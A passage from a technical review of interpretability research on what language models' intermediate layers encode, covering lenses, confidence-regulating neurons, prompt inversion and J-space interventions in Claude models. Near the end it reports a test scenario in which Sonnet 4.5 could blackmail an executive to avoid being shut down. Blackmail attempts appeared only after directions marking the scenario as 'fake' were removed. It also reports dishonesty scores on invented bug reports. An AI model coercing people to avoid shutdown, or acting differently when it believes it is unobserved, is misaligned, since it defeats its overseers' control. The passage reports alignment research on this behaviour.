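Here c is what the later layer normally adds to the hidden state, and c′ is what it adds when the earlier layer is missing. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' contributions a good deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it affected the model's prediction about as strongly. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction largely independently of one another.

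Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect. The architecture explains some of this decline, because a layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and few layers remain near the top. But the number of remaining layers falls gradually, while the measured effect dropped sharply around the middle. At about the same depth, the logit-lens divergence began to fall and the lens's top five tokens began to match the model's final top five.

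The break in the middle is more credible because different measures agree on it than it would be from the lens results alone. But the evidence is narrow, since the researchers used 10 random examples from a set of school mathematics problems unless they stated otherwise. They took the largest change across positions and examples, so one unusual token could determine a value. They also acknowledge that when a layer strengthens an old feature and writes a new one at once, the cosine would show only the strengthening.

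Csordás and colleagues conclude that deeper models don't use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. The models they studied didn't use later layers when mathematics problems were harder or questions had more steps. When they trained linear maps from a shallow Qwen model to a deeper one, each layer corresponded best to the layer at the same relative depth. The deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers.

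*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this work to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models, versions trained to follow instructions, and "distilled" versions trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The study found that models underuse their depth regardless of their size, how they were trained, or how demanding the task is. It relied on cosines and the logit lens, and leaves better-validated measures of effective depth to future research.

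### Early guesses and easy tokens

The tuned lens gives very different readings in the early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied it to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top reading was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% for the final output. Later layers replaced almost 80% of these early readings. Before a model has gathered enough context, its best guess is a common token, and Gupta and colleagues describe the process as guessing first and refining later.

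The logit lens, applied to the same early layers, mostly showed tokens outside the thousand most common. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures, and they are probably right. But the results for Sonnet 4.5 raise the question of whether the frequent tokens come from the model or from the tuned lens. If a tuned lens could extract nothing from an early layer, its best prediction would always be the overall token frequencies, which its offset alone can produce.

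Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens gives common tokens too much weight. They concluded that it doesn't, because the average probabilities in early layers matched those of the final output. But a lens that ignored its input and had learned only the average output would pass this test perfectly. Their other test is more convincing. They retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent reading in early layers.

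The survival rate also suggests that the early readings vary. When an early reading was one of the ten most common tokens, it matched the final output a little over 20% of the time. Those ten tokens together made up only 33% of final outputs, so always guessing the same one would probably succeed less often. Guessing from the current token alone would work better than a constant guess, since some words are very often followed by "of" or "the". A direct test would be to remove the offset, or to give the lens the same average hidden state every time, and count how many of the frequent tokens remain.

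The same question applies to the finding that easy tokens appear early. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the eventual token reached rank 1. Determiners such as "the" reached it at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took about 20 layers. But if the default reading is "the", it will count as an early success whenever "the" turns out to be right. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time a token crosses a rank, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a default that happens to be right may never change.

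Default guesses are less likely to explain the results on facts, at least where the answer is a rare name. When an answer had three tokens, as with "New York City", the first reached rank 1 at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is much easier to predict. For correct answers, the first token of a multi-token answer also appeared at a later layer than a single-token answer did, but this difference disappeared for incorrect answers.

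These results need not conflict with the finding of Csordás and colleagues that harder problems don't use more depth. Gupta and colleagues asked when a token first ranks highest in the reading, while Csordás and colleagues asked which layers affect later computation. A layer may still matter after the right token ranks first, for example by raising its probability from 40% to 80%.

Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't need a lens. They took a hidden state from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", and copied it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D. Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the letters when the hidden state was copied into an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied into a later one. By that depth, the hidden state limited the answer to a few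 options, and later layers no longer replaced them with the letters.

The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change well in three of the four models, but not in Llama 3 8B, partly because "neutral" ranked near the top even though it wasn't one of the options. Where the lens and the intervention agree, the lens's reading is better evidence of what the model does. But agreement in the middle layers doesn't establish that the lens is also right about layer 1.

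### The late switch to the next token

With the J-lens, the next token becomes the top reading much later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the lens's readings in Sonnet 4.5 became meaningful about 38% of the way through the layers. From there to about 92%, the top tokens often named topics or intermediate results. The readings switched to the next output token only in the last 8% or so. In one test, the model copied the word "crookedly" after an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. At the token "ook", the top reading was "orange" across a range of layers and became "edly", the rest of the word, only in the final layers.

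The researchers based the boundary on several measurements. The share of positions where the J-lens correctly read the next token was close to zero in most early layers, rose slowly in the middle layers and jumped in the last few. In the middle layers, the top reading tended to stay the same from one position to the next, as a topic would. It persisted less in the final layers, where it has to change with almost every token. The researchers confirmed their key results on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They caution that some models change more gradually, and that looking at only 25 layers makes the boundaries seem sharper than they are.

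Part of the switch follows from how the lens works. With few layers left, J_l approaches the identity, so the J-lens approaches the logit lens and then the model's output. The default J-lens also averages over effects on later positions, which could favour lasting topics over the immediate next token. But the researchers report qualitatively similar results for a version restricted to the current position, so the averaging can't be the whole explanation. They also sometimes got cleaner J-lens readings when they left the model's last layer out of the calculation. They suspect that this layer mostly fine-tunes next-token probabilities.

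Hidden states can start moving toward the output around the middle of the network even if the top reading doesn't switch to the output token until 92% of the way through. Suppose the model ends up nearly certain of "edly". If the probability of "edly" in the intermediate readings rises from 0.1% to 10%, the divergence from the output falls from about 10 bits to 3.3, a drop of two thirds. But if "orange" has a probability of 30% at that point, it is still the top reading.

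## What the final hidden state holds besides the next token

When a lens shows "edly" in the last layers, the unembedding gives "edly" the highest score, but the rest of the hidden state may lie in other directions. Some of it affects how confident the prediction is, and some carries information about the prompt and about tokens further ahead.

### The same prediction from different vectors

Suppose a model has hidden states of three numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Their rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0, 0) for "cat", (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (−1, 0, 0) for "the", so no row uses the third number. The model divides each final state by its root mean square, which is 1.15 for (2, 0, 0) and 3.11 for (2, 0, 5):

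| Final state | After normalisation | Logits of cat, dog, the | Probability of "cat" | Cosine with "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (1.73, 0, 0) | 1.73, 0, −1.73 | 83% | 1 |
| (2, 0, 5) | (0.64, 0, 1.61) | 0.64, 0, −0.64 | 55% | 0.37 |

"Cat" has the highest logit in both cases. The 5 in the second state adds nothing to any logit, but it makes the vector longer. Normalisation gives all states the same length, so the second state keeps a smaller component in the direction that favours "cat", and all its logits shrink by the same factor.

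A state with a low cosine can still produce a confident prediction. If all three rows were five times as long, the second state would give "cat" a probability of 96%, and its cosine with "cat" would still be 0.37.

Real models might nevertheless learn to line up their final states with the rows of the tokens they predict. Something similar, known as neural collapse, happens in image classifiers when training continues long after they stop making errors on the training data. The final states for all images of a class move toward their average, which lines up with that class's row of weights. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for neural collapse in language models, treating each possible next token as a class. They trained models of 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and averaged the final states of all contexts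 followed by the same token.

With larger models and longer training, the states clustered more tightly around their averages. The alignment between those averages and the tokens' rows became more similar across tokens, but not closer overall.

Full collapse was impossible here, partly because the data had 29,233 different tokens and the hidden states had at most 1,024 dimensions. The next token is also often uncertain. Over half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those cases. Both obstacles also apply to large language models, but results from such small models on such simple text can't show how closely the hidden states of large models align.

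### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in real models have much the same effect as the 5 in the example. One is the last-layer GPT-2 neuron mentioned earlier, which makes the model less certain by lengthening the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron. It is neuron 945 in layer 23 of GPT-2 medium and has the 15th largest weights in the model, but its effect on the logits varies less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Since training penalises large weights, a neuron that has them probably does something useful.

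Neuron 2882 in layer 22 has output weights that point almost the opposite way, with a cosine of −0.886, and it lowers the entropy. In the example, adding (0, 0, −5) to (2, 0, 5) gives (2, 0, 0) and restores the confident prediction. But adding the same vector to (2, 0, 0) would make the state longer and the prediction less certain, so the effect of such a neuron depends on what the state already contains. This may explain why raising neuron 945's activation sometimes lowered the entropy. Gurnee and colleagues took that result as a sign that the mechanism may be more complicated. They also cautioned that forcing an activation to a fixed value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text.

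Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied these neurons on ordinary web text. They note that Katz and Belinkov had already observed such neurons in GPT-2, without linking them to entropy. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test with the divisor in the final LayerNorm held at its original value, so that a change in the state's length could no longer affect the logits. Holding the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

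The researchers also found that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into roughly a dozen directions to which the unembedding barely responds. A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix divides GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional hidden-state space into 768 perpendicular directions, and each direction's singular value measures how strongly the unembedding responds to it. The values are close to zero from about the 755th direction on.

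Dropout may help create these directions during training. It sets random values to zero, so the model learns to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so.

Researchers found entropy neurons in seven models from five families, the largest of which was LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of these neurons' effect came through the final normalisation. In Pythia and Gemma the share was 30% to 40%, so the neurons in those models mostly act on the logits directly.

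Lowering confidence can reduce a model's average loss even when its top prediction is usually right. Suppose a model gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 99%, but that token is correct only 90% of the time. Reducing the probability to 90% lowers the average loss from 0.47 to 0.33, even though the loss on correct predictions rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small seems to provide this kind of protection. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss.

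The neuron is especially active in repeated text, where GPT-2 becomes very confident. The researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, the entropy during the second pass fell by up to 70%. For naturally occurring repetitions of six tokens, it fell by up to 20%.

This activity depends on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. When the researchers made the strongest of these heads attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token comes next, so the neuron responds mainly to the repetition itself.

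### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that change the model's confidence by changing the logits directly. When a model is uncertain, its output tends to resemble the overall frequencies of tokens in its training text. These neurons can move the output toward or away from those frequencies by adding or subtracting a multiple of each token's log frequency from its logit. If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "cat", adding 0.1 times the log frequency about doubles the probability of "the" relative to "cat".

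To find such neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, then restored the part of the logits that lay along the direction of the log frequencies. If restoring that part undid much of the change in loss, the neuron had acted largely through that direction. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, where roughly 60% of the effect came through that direction.

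Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia-410M moves the output closer to the overall token frequencies by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. The researchers infer that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. The neuron's main effect is on confidence, though someone who looked only at the tokens it promotes might think it detects rare words.

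Stolfo and colleagues note that they have no precise definition of confidence and use entropy and closeness to token frequencies as rough substitutes. They also studied only last-layer neurons, so other parts of a model may regulate confidence too.

### Tokens further ahead

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to lead the model to predict "New", but it may also contain information about "York". Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested this by copying single hidden states into an unrelated run of the same model. They trained a short prompt to bring out this information, replaced the hidden state at its last token with the copied one, and let the remaining layers continue from there. The model then received "New" and had to predict the next token.

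On 1,000 test tokens, the predictions matched the original ones about 48% of the time when the state came from a middle layer. A baseline using only information about which tokens often follow each other reached 20.1%. Linear maps that predicted the later token directly from the state reached about 25% at layer 14 of 28, so most of the advantage over the baseline came from processing the state with the model's own layers.

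Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Accuracy was no higher for names of several tokens, so memorised names don't account for the result.

The 48% probably overstates what a typical state contains, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The baseline is also weak because it only looks up common pairs, and a model that receives the trained prompt and "New" can do more than that even without the copied state. A stricter baseline would give the model the trained prompt and "New" but not the copied state.

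Accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked in the last. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that middle layers encode the later tokens, but the method is biased towards those layers. A copied state can affect the prediction after "New" only through attention in the layers above it. The last layer has no layers above it, so a state copied there can't help predict "York", whatever it contains.

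Systems that speed up text generation provide better evidence about the last layer. *Medusa* (2024) adds small networks, called heads, that guess several later tokens at once for the full model to check. One version trains only the heads and leaves the original model unchanged. According to *Hydra* (2024), such heads receive only the last layer's hidden state at the latest token. If the heads predict later tokens better than chance, that state must contain some information about those tokens, though the information may be limited or hard to use. Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, found that the hidden layers of ordinary models are so specialised for the next token that adding such heads is difficult. Training the heads together with the model helped but didn't remove the problem.

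A hidden state can hold information about later tokens even if the model doesn't plan ahead. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one. In the "breadcrumbs" case, the information most useful for predicting the next token also happens to be useful later. To predict "New" after "located in", for instance, a model may need to represent New York, which also makes "York" predictable. The study found little pre-caching in models of GPT-2's size but more in larger ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the amount of planning depended on the task. Models trained to find paths held information about many upcoming steps, while those trained on text from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens.

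In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so something it learns to compute at positions where it is useful will also appear at positions where it isn't. They tested this on a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello and also represents squares that have no bearing on the next move. They retrained the model and divided each training update into a part due to the immediate next move, a part due to later positions drawing on this one (pre-caching), and a part due to shared weights. For the irrelevant squares, shared weights had the largest estimated influence, followed by pre-caching, and the effect of the immediate next move was indistinguishable from zero.

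### The prompt itself

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state at the last token. For any two prompts, they treat the squared distance between the final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, because the transformer's operations are real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Random weights have zero probability of landing in that set, just as a random point in a square has zero probability of landing on a given curve. The researchers construct weights that give the two prompts different final states, which shows that the function isn't zero everywhere. They then show that gradient descent doesn't move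 the weights into the measure-zero set.

They also compared the final states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no two that matched. They counted two states as a match only if the distance between them was below 0.000001. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62.

The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because information can survive in a form that is nearly impossible to use. For example, the formula a + b/1,000,000 gives a different result for every pair of whole numbers below 1,000, but a tiny error in the result makes b unrecoverable. The theorem also holds for untrained networks, so it doesn't show that models learn to preserve their prompts. And it assumes exact real numbers, while computers round them. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. At 16 bits each, it can take at most 2^65,536 values, but there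 are about 2^67,900 possible prompts of 4,000 tokens. Some of these prompts must therefore share a final state, although nearly all prompts of that length are meaningless strings.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers prompts in practice. It needs the hidden states of one layer at every position and reconstructs the text from left to right. Once it knows the first four tokens, it tries candidates for the fifth until one reproduces the observed fifth state. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. However, the algorithm only has to identify one token from each state, because it already knows the earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of efficiently recovering a whole prompt from its last state alone to future work.

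SIPIT's success still shows that hidden states reveal the current token, and this holds even in the last layer. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used only GPT-2's last-layer states, again at every position. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding until it produces the observed state, then tests the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidates. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings are close to many others. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the methods, so these failures came from the search rather than from missing information. Even if early neurons remove some information about the input token, GPT-2's last layer retains enough to distinguish it from other tokens.

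Some information about the prompt even reaches the output probabilities. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) recovers prompts from the probabilities for a single next token. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the probabilities from several steps of generation. They trained their method on only 16 steps, but using 32 raised recovery by 5 to 27 percentage points. Small differences among the probabilities of unlikely tokens can contain clues about the prompt, even when the most likely token is the same.

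### Why most of this has no further effect

No attention step follows the last layer, so in ordinary generation only the final normalisation and the unembedding use its output. Later positions draw on the layers below, which is why *Internal Planning in Language Models* counts only those layers as computation that can help with later tokens.

The final state at "in" can therefore influence later text only through the token the model picks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this choice conveys at most 15.6 bits. Any information about "York" in that state is lost once the model has chosen "New". The model can still write "York", because later positions have access to the lower layers at "in" and to the new token.

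The same limit applies during training. The loss on "York" sends no gradient back through the final state at "in", so pre-caching can't shape that state directly. Any information the state holds about later tokens must come from lower layers, from shared weights, or from computations that also help with the next token. Draft heads, and models that feed the final state back in as input, change this by giving that state a second use.

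Convergence toward the next token can therefore mean only that the part of the hidden state that affects the logits comes to produce the final probabilities. In the example, (2, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −5) give identical probabilities, although the cosine between them is −0.72. A lens would show the same progress toward "cat" for both. Researchers have to compare a state directly with a token's vector to find out whether it has come to resemble that token, and they have to try to recover other information from the state to find out whether that information has been lost.

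## Whether the middle layers work with words

A lens can return only tokens, so its readings from the middle layers are tokens such as "Mars" and "orange". But a token is often only part of a word. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces means north or east. A model has to combine the pieces before it can use the meaning of such a word.

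### From tokens to words

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models combine a word's tokens into a representation of the whole word in their early and middle layers, at the position of the last token. The researchers took words that normally have a token of their own and split them, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The hidden state at the last piece came to represent the whole word. The same happened with many misspelled words.

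Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for words that have no token of their own, because no vocabulary item could match them. They took the hidden state at such a word's last piece and fed it back to the model as an input embedding. The model could use it as the complete word, although it had never received such a vector as input during training. They conclude that models have an inner lexicon larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

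In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to recover the current and previous tokens from the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. At the last token of a name or a multi-token word, the classifiers' accuracy fell rapidly in the early layers. They used this drop to search for the units in each model's inner lexicon.

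The effect is called erasure, but a linear classifier can fail to detect information that is still there. Even GPT-2's last layer reveals the input token, so the Llama models may shrink or re-encode information about the separate tokens rather than delete it.

### English in the middle of other languages

If the middle layers represent whole words, they might represent them in a particular language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2 models on prompts with one correct next token in a language other than English. In one prompt, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. The lens gave no sensible reading in the early layers. In the middle layers, it gave the English "flower" a higher probability than the Chinese word, which became more probable only near the final layer.

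Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language, and that these concepts lie closer to English because English dominated the training text. They prefer this interpretation to the apparent one, that the model translates into English and back. Suppose the concept of a flower gives the English token a logit of 3 and the Chinese token a logit of 2. If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 73%, even if the hidden state pointed along neither token's row.

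Later experiments support both the shared concepts and the pull toward English. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues copied hidden states between translation prompts and could change the concept and the output language independently. When they inserted a concept's hidden state averaged over several languages, the models translated the concept better. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar steered models by adding a direction to the hidden state. This worked better when they computed the direction from English text, even if the model was reading and writing another language.

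Similar results come from the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which assigns each token a direction according to its average effect on present and later outputs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers, along with the Chinese answer and the word "Chinese". When the researchers replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

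The English-labelled direction therefore affects the Chinese answer. It may still represent a concept rather than an English word, since a language-neutral concept of bigness would also make "big" more likely in English text. Some units in the same study seem to convert concepts into words of a particular language. One transcoder feature responds to the concept of water in several languages combined with common French words, and it promotes "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". Another does the same for love and promotes "am", the start of "amour".

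### Measuring the J-space

Tokens outnumber the dimensions of the hidden state, so a sum of enough J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any hidden state. Describing a state as a sum of these vectors is informative only if the sum uses few of them. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all sums of a limited number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space part of a hidden state is the nearest such sum.

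The size of a hidden state's J-space part depends on how many J-lens vectors are allowed. If the J-lens vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only one is allowed, the J-space part of (3, 1) is (3, 0), which accounts for 90% of its squared length. If two are allowed, it is the whole vector. The researchers therefore subtracted what the same number of random vectors would explain. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors typically contributed more than random ones, and together they explained at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states after this subtraction.

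The researchers also sorted sparse autoencoder features by how sharply each pointed to a few J-lens vectors. Excluding features that simply drive the next token, at most about 15% passed their cut-off in any layer. Many of the others track details of form, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

To test what the J-lens vectors do, the researchers exchanged one word for another inside a hidden state h:

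c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the J-lens vectors of the two words, and multiplying the state by the pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the amount of each in the state. σ swaps these two amounts, so a state with 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby" ends up with 1 of "soccer" and 5 of "rugby". The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

### What the model can report

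In the first test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the answer. After the researchers swapped it for "rugby", the model named rugby. They repeated the swap across 14 categories, choosing targets that weren't already among the model's ten most likely answers. In 88% of trials, the target rose into the top five.

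This success isn't surprising, because J-lens vectors are defined as directions that make the model more likely to produce a word. For a more informative test, the researchers represented each concept without using the lens. They asked the model to tell them about the concept, recorded the hidden state just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this concept vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens sum accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance, but swapping it brought the target into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

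Even the 5% depended on the J-space. When the researchers repeated the test while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, the remainder had no effect. Later layers had apparently used the remainder to rebuild the concept in the J-space.

These percentages compare vectors the researchers had rescaled to equal length. In the original concept vector, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling increased its relative size almost fourfold. The test therefore measures each direction's effect per unit of length, not its usual contribution. A second experiment largely removes this concern. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, added a concept to the hidden states of the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The J-space part produced correct reports nearly as often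 as pure J-lens vectors, while the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

### Silent arithmetic

The model can also hold a calculation in the J-space while it writes something else. In a variant of the citrus-fruit test, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven", none of which were in the copied text.

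The model has limited control over such contents. The target almost never appeared in the J-lens when the prompt didn't mention it. But mentioning the target had nearly the same effect as telling the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it hardly helped keep it out. Calling the target irrelevant to the task worked better.

A related experiment separates a property of the text from the word for that property. When the model was told to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "Python" rose in the J-lens, but a classifier for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, barely responded. For a past-tense sentence, a classifier for tense responded strongly, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. The model can thus represent the tense of a sentence without activating a word for it.

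### Reasoning in several steps

The question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" requires an intermediate step, "spider", that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap changed the answer to match the new intermediate step in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

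The vector for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6", in which case the swap would act on the answer directly. To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate step with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the intermediate swaps worked only because they contained part of the answer, both kinds should have taken effect at the same depth.

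The researchers also measured the intermediate step without the J-lens. They averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same thing, for example China, through different clues and asked different questions about it. From this they subtracted the average over all intermediate steps. The J-space part, now a sum of 25 J-lens vectors, typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance. The table compares the results on 90 questions with those from the naming task:

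| What the researchers swapped | Named item reached the top five | Answer to a two-step question became the top one |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately measured vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For two-step questions, the remainder considerably affects the answer on its own. It contains enough information about China for later layers to activate the corresponding words, and most of its effect on the answer then passes through those words.

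In longer calculations, intermediate results appear in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 followed around 79%, and the answer, 49, came in the final layers. The researchers confirmed this timing without the lens by changing each intermediate value with ordinary activation averages. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, and changing 42 did so around layer 79.

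But not every step of this calculation involves words. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readout also included "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping the directions for 4 or 17, however, had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space and activate only the result there.

Several different computations can use the same word direction. After "France" was swapped for "China", the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the intended top answer, and doubling the swaps' strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the number swaps did. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers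 outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the number tokens.

The J-space also contains unspoken judgements. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens while the model was still reading the scenario. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 unmodified runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words.

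Another experiment changed the J-space through training. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs that an agent had invented. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. The training therefore changed the model's behavior even without interruptions, mostly through the directions for those words.

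### What works without the J-space

Some tasks use information that is also in the J-space but don't rely on that copy. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the language was French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar for eight passages.

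In other tasks, the information doesn't appear in the J-space until the model needs it for something else. A model has to track the length of a line to break it in the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the J-lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Numbers appeared even more often when the model had to give only the number's first letter.

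To test a wider range of abilities, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position in a band of middle layers. They kept the vectors for tokens that were candidates for the upcoming output, so that the test would affect reasoning more than the choice of the next word. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but most ordinary next-token predictions stayed the same.

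| Little or no loss | Well below the level of the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with free answers |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summaries |
| Classifying sentiment | Analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Sonnets and decoding a simple cipher |

Both columns include tests of factual knowledge, so the distinction between recall and reasoning doesn't fully explain the division. One difference is that multiple-choice questions let the model recognise an answer, while trivia questions require it to produce one. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that written steps replace some of what the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

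The model also used less language about feelings and sensations when describing itself and imaginary people, although its answers remained fluent. The procedure left in place weaker J-lens vectors, J-lens vectors for likely outputs, and everything outside the chosen layers, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as deleting the J-space entirely. Abilities that survived may still use some of what remained.

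### What a lens made of tokens can miss

The J-lens would return tokens even if the middle layers contained nothing like a word. The swaps show that some of the lens's vectors affect the model's output, but not that the model divides concepts the same way the tokenizer divides text. The lens also shows longer words only in fragments and leaves out relations. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them.

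Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tried to remove the limit to single tokens with what they call a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, a language model wrote short passages that led up to the word and stopped just before it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages and calculated

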